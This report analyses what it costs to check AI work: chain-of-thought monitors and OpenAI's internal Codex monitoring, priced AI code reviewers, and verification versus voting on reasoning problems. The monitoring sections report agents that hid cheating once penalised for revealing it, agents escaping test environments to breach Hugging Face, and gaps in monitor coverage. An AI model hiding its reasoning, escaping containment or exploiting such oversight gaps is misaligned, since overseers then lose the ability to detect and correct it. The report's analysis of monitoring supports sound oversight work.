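Guan and colleagues also tested whether a weak monitor improves with more computing power. They used several monitors, at different reasoning settings, to check the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger monitors did better, and reasoning models did better when they thought for longer. For the small model o4-mini, extra thinking helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it could read only the actions.

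Extra thinking is fairly cheap for a small monitor. If a monitor costs a fifth as much per token as the agent, and its output grows from a tenth of the agent's to a fifth, its cost rises from 6% to 8% of the cost of the agent's writing. With a monitor that costs as much per token as the agent, the same change would raise the cost from 30% to 40%.

### The monitorability tax

Agents that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor, since they leave more evidence. They may also have less control over their reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, the models mostly failed to follow them, and failed more often the longer they reasoned.

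Longer reasoning costs more for the agent to write and proportionally more for the monitor to read, so the overhead ratio doesn't reflect the increase.

A developer can also switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI often found such models easier to monitor than larger ones of equal capability. It tested a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, each trained with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

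OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The first is the extra inference compute the smaller model needs to match the larger one. The second is a small loss of capability for a developer who would have spent that compute anyway, since the larger model would have done slightly better on the task if it had also reasoned for longer.

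A ratio of monitor cost to task cost doesn't capture the first cost. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra can do a job by writing 10,000 tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol needs 60,000 to do it equally well. GPT-6 Luna monitors either model by reading what it wrote. The token counts are invented, and the prices are the list prices for December 2026.

| | Astra, brief reasoning | Sol, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $0.40 | $0.60 |
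| Cost of Luna's reading | $0.001 | $0.006 |
| Monitor's cost ÷ task cost | 0.25% | 1% |
| Total extra cost compared with Astra unmonitored | 0.25% | 51.5% |

A developer who switched to Sol to make monitoring easier could truthfully report a 1% overhead, even though the switch would have raised the bill by half. The fair comparison is with what the developer would have run if monitoring were not a concern.

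A price cut on the larger model alone increases this tax. Before November 2026, Astra cost $50 per million output tokens, so the same 10,000 tokens cost 50 cents and Sol's long reasoning added 20% to the cost of the work. Astra's price then fell by a fifth, which raised the added cost to 50%. Sol would now be cheaper if it needed less than four times as many tokens as Astra, though the user might have to wait longer for an answer.

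OpenAI's evidence for the trade-off is fairly weak. It trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend. The capability tests were also close to what the models had trained on, so the amount of extra reasoning a smaller model needs to match a larger one could be different for ordinary office work or long agent tasks.

OpenAI found that asking an agent follow-up questions is a cheaper way to get more reasoning for the monitor to read. With the original conversation still in context, the developer asks a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gives the monitor the reasoning the agent writes before replying. This improved monitorability, particularly for agents that had reasoned briefly the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the reply, because agents revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. If a developer asked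 follow-up questions about 5% of tasks, and this added 20% to the cost of each of those tasks, the average overhead would be 1%.

Baker and colleagues had earlier used the term "monitorability tax" for the performance, rather than money, that a developer may give up to keep a model's reasoning informative. A developer could use the monitor in training to penalise an agent whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. When the researchers tried this, it helped at first, but with enough training the agent kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. To avoid this, a developer has to forgo that kind of training and may end up with a slightly worse model.

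OpenAI now accepts this cost in its own training. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample and doesn't change its reward, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI applies this kind of monitoring to its employees' use of Codex. In October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a four-layer system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal Codex traffic. It also covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the coverage as all internal deployments that use tools.

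For less sensitive work, the system is a cascade in which probes, like the ones in Anthropic's misuse classifiers, screen the traffic first. A model then reviews whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. If the probes flagged 5%, the model would review just under 10% of the traffic.

Internal Codex traffic skips the probes, so the reviewer checks all of it. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the probes' sensitivity, perhaps because they would flag so much of the traffic that screening it would save little. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail and can run code to test the evidence.

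OpenAI appears to have published only a total compute overhead of 20% for all its internal monitoring, with no separate figure for coding agents. This matches the cost of one full reading by an equally priced model, but the match is probably a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure measures compute and includes the investigations.

OpenAI seems to use a fairly expensive model as its monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol, which explains part of the advantage and suggests that Sol is the model it uses. At the prices just before OpenAI's September cuts, having Sol read what GPT-6 Astra wrote would have cost 8% as much as writing it, compared with 0.4% for Luna. OpenAI gave no detection rates, so we can't tell how much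 extra protection Sol provides for 20 times the cost.

The breach involving Hugging Face shows the harm that can result from leaving work unmonitored. It began during cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour, it found that its current monitoring system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, made with hindsight.

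Coverage can also be lower than a company believes. METR and Redwood Research tested the pre-expansion version of the internal system in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems they found. Gaps like this make the overhead ratio look better because the company pays for fewer checks on the same amount of work.

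The staff time needed to handle alerts also limits the system, and token prices don't include it. Guan and colleagues had said that false positives were not much of a bottleneck when OpenAI monitored Codex for deception. By October 2026, according to Diario TI, false alarms were preventing OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts on around the clock for all its work. Only an alert from frontier training could wake someone at night, and the company had turned off urgent alerts entirely for internal Codex traffic. Cheaper tokens could help if OpenAI spent the savings on more thorough automated investigations, so that fewer false alarms reached a person.

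## Automated code review at 25 cents and at 25 dollars

Code review checks an agent's finished work. Before a proposed change, called a pull request, goes into a project's main code, another programmer usually reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. The code-hosting companies GitHub and GitLab, along with several others, now sell AI reviewers for pull requests. The cheapest charge about 20 cents a review and the most expensive about $20, although they all check the same kind of work.

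Agents have increased the demand for these reviewers by writing so much code. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*.

### What a review costs and what it includes

Anthropic's Code Review is the most expensive of the products. The March 2026 launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, discard those they can't confirm, and rank the rest by severity. Large or complex changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

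Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly every change its own engineers propose. The share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Code Review reports issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It reports issues in 31% of changes under 50 lines, where the average is 0.5.

The price per finding therefore varies with the size of the change. A $25 review of a large change costs about $3.30 per issue found, while a $15 review of a small one costs $30 per issue, though many small changes probably cost less than $15 to review. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

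GitLab charges 25 cents for any review, however large the change. Its reviewer scans the change, looks up related files and takes the project's test results and security findings into account, according to GitLab's *Agentic code reviews for $0.25 each* (2026). The announcement gives no figures for how many bugs the reviewer catches. A flat price is easy to budget for, but it gives GitLab a reason to limit the tokens each review uses.

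Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published unusually detailed costs for the code review system it built for its own engineers. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers, each looking for a different kind of problem, and a coordinator that removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings and writes a single comment. Over 30 days in March and April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. The average review cost $1.19 and the median $0.98. Because Cloudflare reviews a change again when its author pushes a new version, the average change got 2.7 reviews and cost about $3.25 to review.

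Cloudflare chooses the model for each job by how hard the job is:

| Job | Models | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating and making the final judgement | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | 52% |
| Code quality, security, performance | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 46% |
| Documentation, releases, instructions for agents | Kimi K2.5 | 0% |

The strongest models account for more than half of the cost, although the coordinator that runs on them is only one of up to eight agents. Kimi appears to be free because it runs on Cloudflare's own AI service. Even at $1 per million tokens, Kimi's 12 billion tokens would have added only about 9 cents to each review.

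The system also adjusts the number of reviewers to the size of the change. A change of ten lines or fewer gets one reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, at an average of 20 cents. Reviewing a change of up to 100 lines costs 67 cents, and a larger one gets the full set of reviewers for $1.68. Compared with paying $1.68 every time, this saves at most 29%, because 60% of reviews use the full set.

GitHub meters reviews by Copilot, its AI assistant. At the start of December, it began having several AI reviewers examine the same change independently and added a third, more thorough level of review. The table uses results from GitHub's own tests, as reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

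| Level | How it works | Median cost | Issues caught | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers vote on each finding | $0.19 | 57% | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three reviewers, and another that checks their findings | $1.18 | 61% | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight reviewers using three models, and another that checks their findings | $7.90 | 67% | 12 minutes |

Max costs 42 times as much as Lite and catches 10 percentage points more of the issues. If the average change contained one issue, moving from Lite to Balanced would cost about $25 for each extra issue caught, and moving from Balanced to Max would cost about $112. At $100 an hour, that is 15 minutes and 67 minutes of an engineer's time. Moving to Max could easily be worth it for a bug that would take a day to trace later. The comparison is rough, though, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull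 requests, some from outside GitHub and Microsoft, but tested Max only on 30,000 reviews inside the two companies.

Part of the gain from using several reviewers comes without extra spending. On a benchmark of 219 changes to open-source projects, GitHub gave every set-up a budget of $3 per review. The best single-model set-up caught 61.3% of critical bugs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%.

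Since June 2026, GitHub has charged for the machine time that a review of a private project uses, on top of the model (GitHub, 2026). This is one of the set-up costs that don't necessarily fall when tokens get cheaper.

Review prices have mostly stayed the same while token prices fell. In late October, Anthropic's documentation still gave an average of $15 to $25 per review. GitLab still listed four reviews for a dollar in late November. Bugbot, the reviewer made by the coding-tool company Cursor, cost $1.00 to $1.50 per run when Cursor introduced usage-based pricing in May, and still did in August. Cloudflare's figure dates from the spring. Opus has become 20% cheaper since, so if all of Cloudflare's token costs fell by as much, an average review would now cost about 95 cents.

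A seller doesn't have to pass on a cut in token prices. GitLab charges about 15 cents for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.5 cents for a call to Haiku 5.5, although Anthropic lists the newer model at a tenth of the older one's price. A seller can also use the saving to make reviews more thorough. GitHub may have done this when it assigned four reviewers even to its cheapest level of review, but it didn't attribute the change to cheaper tokens.

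### Dividing by the agent's cost or by the engineer's

For a change that an agent wrote, the overhead ratio is the price of the review divided by the cost of running the agent. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding tasks, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting cost an average of $11.42 a task, according to Mynavi News' *GitHub Copilot Fusion一般提供開始、Claude Codeに迫る性能でコストは約半分* (2026). Copilot Fusion, a GitHub product that chooses and combines models automatically, averaged $5.59 and scored two points lower.

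The alternative is to divide the cost of the review by the cost of having an engineer write the change. At $100 an hour, half a day's work costs $400.

| Review | Price | Share of Claude Code's $11.42 | Share of Copilot Fusion's $5.59 | Share of an engineer's $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Lite | $0.19 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.05% |
| GitLab | $0.25 | 2.2% | 4.5% | 0.06% |
| Copilot Balanced | $1.18 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
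| Cloudflare, all reviews of one change | $3.25 | 28% | 58% | 0.8% |
| Copilot Max | $7.90 | 69% | 141% | 2% |
| Anthropic | $20 | 175% | 358% | 5% |

A $20 review costs nearly twice as much as Claude Code's work on the change, but only a twentieth as much as the engineer's. A seller will prefer to cite the comparison with the engineer.

The benchmark tasks may be harder than the average pull request, and the agents were running at expensive settings, so most agent-written changes probably cost less than $11.42, which would make the first ratio higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs large companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, which is less than the price of one typical Code Review. But the $11.42 excludes the cost of the time someone spent directing the agent. If that person spent half an hour on instructions and corrections, the change cost about $61,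 and a $20 review adds 33%.

The better figure to divide by depends on how the firm would otherwise spend the money. If a team has a fixed AI budget, paying for a review leaves less for its agents to write code. A team that is short of engineers should instead compare the price of a review with the cost of engineers' time, of which $20 buys 12 minutes.

GitLab's advertising compares a 25-cent automated review with a manual review, which it puts at roughly 15 minutes of a senior engineer's time, or about $25, and concludes that the automated review saves 99%. GitLab gives no data for the 15 minutes, and the saving depends on the automated review replacing the manual one. If an engineer still spends 15 minutes on the change, the cost of review rises from $25.00 to $25.25.

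Most sellers don't claim their product replaces the engineer. Anthropic leaves approval to a person. In its documentation, GitHub advises customers to add a human review, though it is previewing an option that lets Copilot's approval count like a colleague's. Cloudflare says its system isn't a replacement for human review yet, because AI reviewers often miss flaws in a system's overall design or the damage a change does to other systems.

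By GitLab's method, its rival's $20 review would also be worth buying, since it would save money if it replaced $25 of an engineer's time. If an automated review doesn't replace the engineer, a 25-cent review pays for itself by saving nine seconds of the engineer's time, while a $20 review has to save 12 minutes or prevent a bug that would have cost more than $20 to fix.

If all tokens became ten times cheaper, the $20 review would still cost 175% as much as Claude Code's work, but its cost relative to a $25 manual review would fall from 80% to 8%. Cheaper tokens therefore make automated review more affordable for a firm that uses it to save engineers' time, but they don't help a firm that has to choose between reviewing code and generating more of it.

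GitHub's efforts to save tokens are an example of the costs of coding and code review falling together. @IT's *「トークンを削ったのにコストが増えた」 GitHubが明かすAIコーディング“効率化の落とし穴* explains that in September 2026 GitHub described several changes to the software that runs both its agents and Copilot's code review. One change was to stop numbering every line of each file an agent opened, which cut model costs by about 5% on benchmarks.

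At GitLab, by contrast, the cost of writing code can fall while the price of a review stays flat. GitLab charges for most of its agents by the model call, and a dollar buys 1.35 calls to Opus 5.5. If an agent needs 20 calls to write a change, the change costs $14.81 and a 25-cent review adds 1.7%. In November 2026, GitLab announced that its agents now need fewer calls, so most customers' credits will go up to twice as far. If the agent needs only ten calls, the same change costs $7.41 and the review adds 3.4%. The review is still very cheap, but its cost relative to writing the change has doubled.

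### OpenAI's own reviewer

At these prices a review can cost more than the work it checks, but OpenAI's experience suggests it doesn't have to. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day. That many reviews would cost $25,000 a day at 25 cents each, or $2 million a day at $20 each.

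The researchers argue that checking code can take fewer tokens than writing it, because a programmer, human or AI, may have to explore many possibilities to write a correct change, while a reviewer needs to find only one thing wrong with it. To test this, they varied GPT-5.1-Codex's token budget and measured its recall, the share of known bugs it found. An earlier reviewer had reported these bugs, and people had confirmed them.

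The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. A bigger budget mainly helped it judge its own findings better and raise fewer false alarms. But when the researchers cut the budget, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

This could become a problem as agents write more code. To keep catching the same share of bugs, a developer may have to spend more on each review, which would raise the overhead ratio even if token prices fell for everyone. OpenAI suggests that bugs in model-written code may be harder to check for. In this case the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so OpenAI expects its writing and reviewing abilities to rise together, and it watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks.

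The test probably makes small budgets look better than they are. It included only bugs that a similar model had already found, so it left out any that both models would miss. It also gave larger budgets no credit for new findings, because nobody had checked whether they were correct.

Evidence from daily use is more mixed. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely on its own in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. That rate is 53% for pull requests written by people and 52.7% across OpenAI's internal use. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on model-written code. The seven-point gap could mean that its comments on such code are slightly worse, or that people are less willing to correct code they didn't write.

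OpenAI also found that showing the model only the changed lines is the fastest method but misses how the change affects the rest of the project. When GPT-5 could search the whole project and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. This extra work helps explain why a review can cost dollars even when the change is short. Cloudflare's system uses about 900,000 tokens per review, most of them cheap cached ones.

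The reviewer could have reported more bugs than it does. The researchers deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using a check that is slow or noisy, and a check that nobody uses catches nothing. They wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximise

usefulness = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

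If a comment is 75% likely to be right and would save an hour of work worth $100, its expected saving is $75. If an engineer needs five minutes ($8.33) to check it, and the 25% chance of a false alarm would cost another $20 in lost time and trust, the comment is worth $75 − $8.33 − $5, or about $62. A comment about a typo that would save $5 of work is worth about −$10, even if it is just as likely to be right.

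The formula includes only costs that fall on people, not the price of tokens. At Anthropic's average of 7.5 findings for a large change, an engineer who spent five minutes checking each finding would need about 38 minutes. That time would cost $62.50, about three times the price of a $20 review.

Cheaper tokens can still help indirectly, because a firm can afford more checks on a comment before anyone reads it. If extra checking raised the chance that the first comment was right from 75% to 90%, the comment would be worth $18 more. By this reasoning, a firm that values its engineers' time highly could sensibly buy a review that costs more than the code did.

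### Spending caps and manual triggers

The controls that sellers provide suggest that many buyers watch their total spending on reviews, even though $20 for a review is cheap compared with an engineer's time. Anthropic's customers can choose which projects Code Review covers and set a monthly spending cap. When a customer reaches the cap, Code Review skips further reviews and leaves a comment explaining why.

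Customers can also set Code Review to run once when someone opens a pull request, every time the author pushes a new version, or only when someone asks for it. Anthropic warns that reviewing every push costs the most. At $20 per review, a change that needed 2.7 reviews, as at Cloudflare, would cost $54 to review.

In July 2026, Anthropic made it harder to buy repeat reviews by accident. Before then, the command for requesting a review also set up another review after every push to the pull request. The same command now starts a single review, and the customer has to add the word "always" to get a review after every push.

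GitHub's Copilot also reviews a pull request only once by default, and it stops when the customer's budget runs out. GitHub tried a broader default in the summer, when switching on its Code Quality product made Copilot review every pull request, every new push and even unfinished drafts. GitHub (2026) reversed this in August, less than three weeks after the launch, saying customers had told it that adding a reviewer should be their choice. GitHub charges the reviews to the customer's Copilot plan, but it didn't mention cost as a reason, and some customers may simply have disliked the extra comments.

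In *BugBot*, a post on Cursor's forum, a customer says their team had to use the reviewer less because they couldn't see which projects or models were raising the bill. Another forum post, *The new usage-based Bugbot pricing punishes iterative workflows and power users*, warns that an agent pushing code in a loop could spend hundreds of dollars unnoticed.

That second customer was objecting to a change in pricing. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) announced a switch from $40 per person per month to between $1.00 and $1.50 per run. A developer with fewer than 27 runs a month saves money, but one whose agent triggers 200 runs pays $200 to $300 instead of $40.

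GitLab says that at $15 to $25 per review, teams ration reviews to their most important changes. GitLab is describing a competitor's product and offers no data, but Anthropic's own documentation recommends the manual setting for busy projects, which has the same effect. GitLab introduced its own spending caps at about the same time as its flat rate, according to InfoQ's *GitLab Adds Flat-Rate Code Reviews, Free-Tier AI Access, and Spending Caps* (2026), although the caps cover all its AI features. Cloudflare, which sells a tool for limiting AI spending, emphasises that customers set the limits in dollars, not tokens.

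A dollar cap makes absolute prices matter, because

share of changes reviewed = monthly cap ÷ (price per review × number of changes)

With a monthly cap of $1,000 and reviews at $20 each, a firm that produces 100 changes a month can review half of them. If the price falls to $10, it can review them all, but if it also starts producing 200 changes a month, it can again review only half. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its engineers' output of code had tripled in a year. A firm that grew that fast would need review prices to fall by two thirds to keep the same coverage under the same cap.

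The available evidence doesn't show how much rationing happens. Sellers have published the controls they offer, but apparently not how many customers set a cap or reach it. A cap may also be a precaution against a runaway agent, set so high that it never stops an ordinary review.

### Whether the overhead ratio explains the rationing

Once a firm reaches its $1,000 cap, it skips the next review whether the change cost $5 or $500 to write. Here the absolute price of review explains buyers' behaviour better than the ratio of that price to the cost of the task.

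The ratio of a review's cost to the cost of the work it checks predicts which reviews buyers will ration about as well as the dollar price does. A $20 review costs more than the agent's work, and its seller provides a cap and recommends running it manually on busy projects. The seller of a 25-cent review, which costs a few per cent as much as the agent's work, tells customers to switch it on for everything. But the $20 review is also the most expensive in dollars. These products all check the same kind of task, so a higher price nearly always means a higher ratio, and we can't tell from comparing them whether buyers respond to the price or the ratio.

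By default, a GitHub Copilot review uses the same monthly credits that a developer uses to write code. On September 1, 2026, the credits included with a Business subscription fell from $30 to $19 per person, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). The $19 covers 100 Lite reviews, 16 Balanced ones or two Max ones, if the developer uses it for nothing else.

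Under such an allowance, or any fixed budget, the ratio of review cost to writing cost determines how many tasks the developer gives up. If a task costs $5.59 to write, adding a Balanced review to every task means doing 17% fewer tasks, and adding a Max review means 59% fewer.

In October, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that an organisation could pay for its members' reviews from its own budget instead. A developer whose organisation does this no longer has to choose between a review and more coding. The organisation still pays, but it can budget for reviews separately, with a dollar limit, which makes the cost of review relative to the coding it checks less visible to everyone involved.

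GitHub (2026) also announced in August that its default review would move from Lite to Balanced, which costs six times as much at December's median prices. GitHub earns more from Balanced reviews, so the change is weak evidence of what customers want. But it suggests that GitHub didn't expect many of them to object to paying about a dollar a review, or 10% to 20% of the cost of the task being checked.

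Subscriptions complicate both explanations. CodeRabbit, a company that specialises in AI code review, charges $24 to $72 per person per month when billed annually, according to VibeTested's *CodeRabbit* (2026). For a developer who opens 20 pull requests a month, the cheapest plan costs $1.20 per pull request, almost the same as a Balanced review from GitHub. The ratio of review cost to task cost is therefore about the same, but the CodeRabbit customer saves nothing by skipping a review. Buyers seem to ration reviews according to the price of the next one as well as the average price.

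Buyers also match the depth of a review to the change. GitHub recommends Lite for routine work and Balanced for complex or sensitive work, and Cloudflare spends 20 cents reviewing a tiny change and $1.68 reviewing a big one. Buyers would do this whether they were trying to keep the overhead ratio steady, since small changes usually cost less to write, or weighing the price of a check against the harm it prevents, since small changes usually contain fewer bugs.

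Cloudflare's rules include one case where those two motives conflict. A change to a file that handles logins or encryption gets the full set of reviewers even if it is a single line long. That line might cost a few cents to write, so the ratio of review cost to writing cost would be very high. Cloudflare accepts this because a mistake there could let an attacker in.

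## Checking answers with a second reasoning run

In many experiments on mathematics and science problems, the same model solves the problems and checks the solutions. Token prices then don't affect the cost of checking relative to solving. A check is worthwhile only if it improves the answer more than using the same number of tokens to solve the problem again.

### Voting and verification

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the simplest way to turn extra solving into better answers. The model solves the problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a program picks the most common answer, which adds almost nothing to the cost. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over dozens of other values, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. If it makes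 the same mistake 60% of the time, more attempts make that mistake more likely to win.

In generative verification, the model reads a solution, writes out a step-by-step check, and ends with a yes or no on whether the answer is correct. A single check is unreliable, so a developer may run several on each solution and average the results. The system then returns the solution with the highest average, even if only one attempt reached it.

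Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for the compute that both methods use. Let S be the number of solutions, V the number of checks on each solution, and λ the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. If writing one solution costs 1, then

total compute = S × (1 + λV)

Voting needs no checks, so it costs S. Verification adds λV to the cost of each solution, which makes λV the overhead ratio.

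Suppose a model writes 8 solutions of 10,000 tokens each and checks each one 4 times, and a check is twice as long as a solution. Checking then costs 2 × 4 = 8 times as much as solving, an overhead ratio of 800%. At GPT-6.2 Sol's output price, the solutions cost $0.80 and the checks $6.40. The $7.20 total would instead pay for 72 solutions and a vote among their answers. This calculation leaves out the cost of reading, which at list prices would add as much as 80 percentage points to the ratio.

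### What happened at equal budgets

Earlier studies compared the two methods at the same number of solutions, ignoring the compute used by the checks, which favors verification. With 32 checks per solution, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needed only a quarter as many solutions to match voting. But Singhi and colleagues allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so the overhead ratio was 6,400%.

For a fairer test, they tried combinations of up to 256 solutions and 32 checks per solution, and compared the share of problems solved at the same compute budget. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as checkers, using example checks written by GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checked solutions without extra training. The problems came from MATH (high-school competition problems), AIME (a harder competition) and GPQA Diamond.

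Voting did better at lower budgets in every case. The table shows how many times as much compute verification needed.

| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
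| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Singhi and colleagues summarise the compute needed to match voting as up to eight times, but two of their own experiments needed more.

In the first experiment, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The biggest verification set-up would use the equivalent of 16,640 solutions (256 × (1 + 2 × 32)), roughly 128 times as many. With solutions of up to 1,024 tokens, that is as many as 17 million tokens a problem. At GPT-6 Luna's price, verification would cost about $8.50 a problem and the vote 7 cents. Verification would answer at most five more of the 128 test problems correctly, at an extra cost of over $200 each.

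Some of the gains are also too small to mean much. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 2.5% gain is less than one problem.

Verification helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it solved up to 30% more problems than voting, probably because a weak model reaches the right answer too rarely for it to win a vote. A Llama 3.1 8B trained to check answers needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that an untrained one did to reach the same score, and Singhi and colleagues expect verification to become more efficient as models get better at it.

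Cheaper tokens can make verification worth buying here, even though they don't change λV. After a tenfold price cut, a buyer with a fixed dollar budget can afford ten times as many tokens, and has little else to spend them on once voting has stopped improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, Singhi and colleagues estimated that the best number of solutions grows with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution to the power 0.39. A buyer with ten times the compute should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. Falling prices therefore justify a higher overhead ratio in this case, about 2.5 times the previous one.

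### Shorter and rarer checks

A developer can lower the ratio by using a checker that doesn't write anything. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to read a solution and score it. They then combined the scores with voting by adding up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and picking the answer with the highest total.

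A test of this on AIME 2025 used 32 solutions per problem from a model with 32 billion parameters. Scoring the solutions took 2% as much compute as writing them, whereas having a 32-billion-parameter checker write one check of each solution took about 155%. Most of that 76-fold difference comes from the scorer being about a twentieth the size of the checker. On one Nvidia H100 chip, writing the solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them took under two seconds, and writing two checks per solution took 57 minutes.

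Accuracy was 66.6% with plain voting and 68.8% with votes weighted by score. Scoring took 2% more compute, less than one more solution would have needed, so it was probably the better use of that compute. The scores didn't replace voting, since picking the highest-scoring solution got only 60.8%. Written checks did better once the available compute reached roughly the amount needed for 35 solutions.

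Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, kept written checks but used them sparingly. Their system works in three steps:

1. When the solver writes a word such as "hmm", the system asks it whether the solution is already complete, and stops it if so.
2. A checker runs several very short checks. If they mostly agree, the system accepts their verdict. Otherwise it runs a few long ones.
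3. If the checker finds an error, the solver gets the explanation and tries once more. The system accepts the second attempt without checking it.

With up to eight short checks, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, while the system wrote 4% fewer tokens than the solver alone. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 50%. On a Chinese olympiad, accuracy stayed at 55.5%, with 20% fewer tokens.

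The tokens saved by stopping early offset those used by the checks. On AIME 2024, stopping early without any checks used 67% as many tokens as the original solver, and the full system used 96%. Checks and retries therefore added tokens equal to 29% of the original solver's use, or 43% of the shortened solver's use. A developer who reported only the 4% saving would hide this fairly high overhead, because a solver can stop early without the checks. On the Chinese olympiad, however, stopping early without them cut accuracy to 44.4%.

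Zhong and colleagues also report that their system needs about a quarter as many solutions as the baseline. They had no results for voting with 2 to 32 solutions and drew a straight line across the gap, so voting might have done nearly as well with far fewer solutions than they assumed.

### Tests from 2026

Three studies from 2026 compared checking with more solving at similar budgets, and none found a clear advantage for checking. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared checking with letting Qwen3-4B write for longer on its first attempt, using 500 problems from MATH.

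| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, 4,096-token limit | 59.0% | 4,313 | |
| Same, then check every solution | 75.5% | 8,125 | 88% |
| Same, then check the 48% most likely to benefit | 76.3% | 7,104 | 65% |
| One solution, 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 5,124 | 19% |

Many of the original solutions failed because they hit the limit before reaching an answer, so the comparison favours a longer limit. Checking can also lower accuracy. On a test of common sense, having the model check every answer reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

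Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran 36 comparisons on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, covering methods such as self-criticism and debate between copies of a model. No method reliably beat voting, which takes the most common answer from several solutions, when both used the same number of written tokens. One comparison applied voting to eight solutions and also asked the model to pick the best of the same eight. Voting did better by 8 and 11 percentage points on two benchmarks with the smallest model, but by only 2 and 1 points with the largest. Its advantage could disappear or reverse in much bigger models.

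A more elaborate checker also showed no clear lead over voting. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, evaluated a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps, has models judge each one, and declines to answer if a step fails. It generated about 8.5 times as many tokens per problem as a single solution. On GPQA, it answered 35% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right. A vote among eight solutions, set to answer equally often, got 82.9% right. The true difference could plausibly range from 8 percentage points in favour of voting to 19 in favour of the checker.

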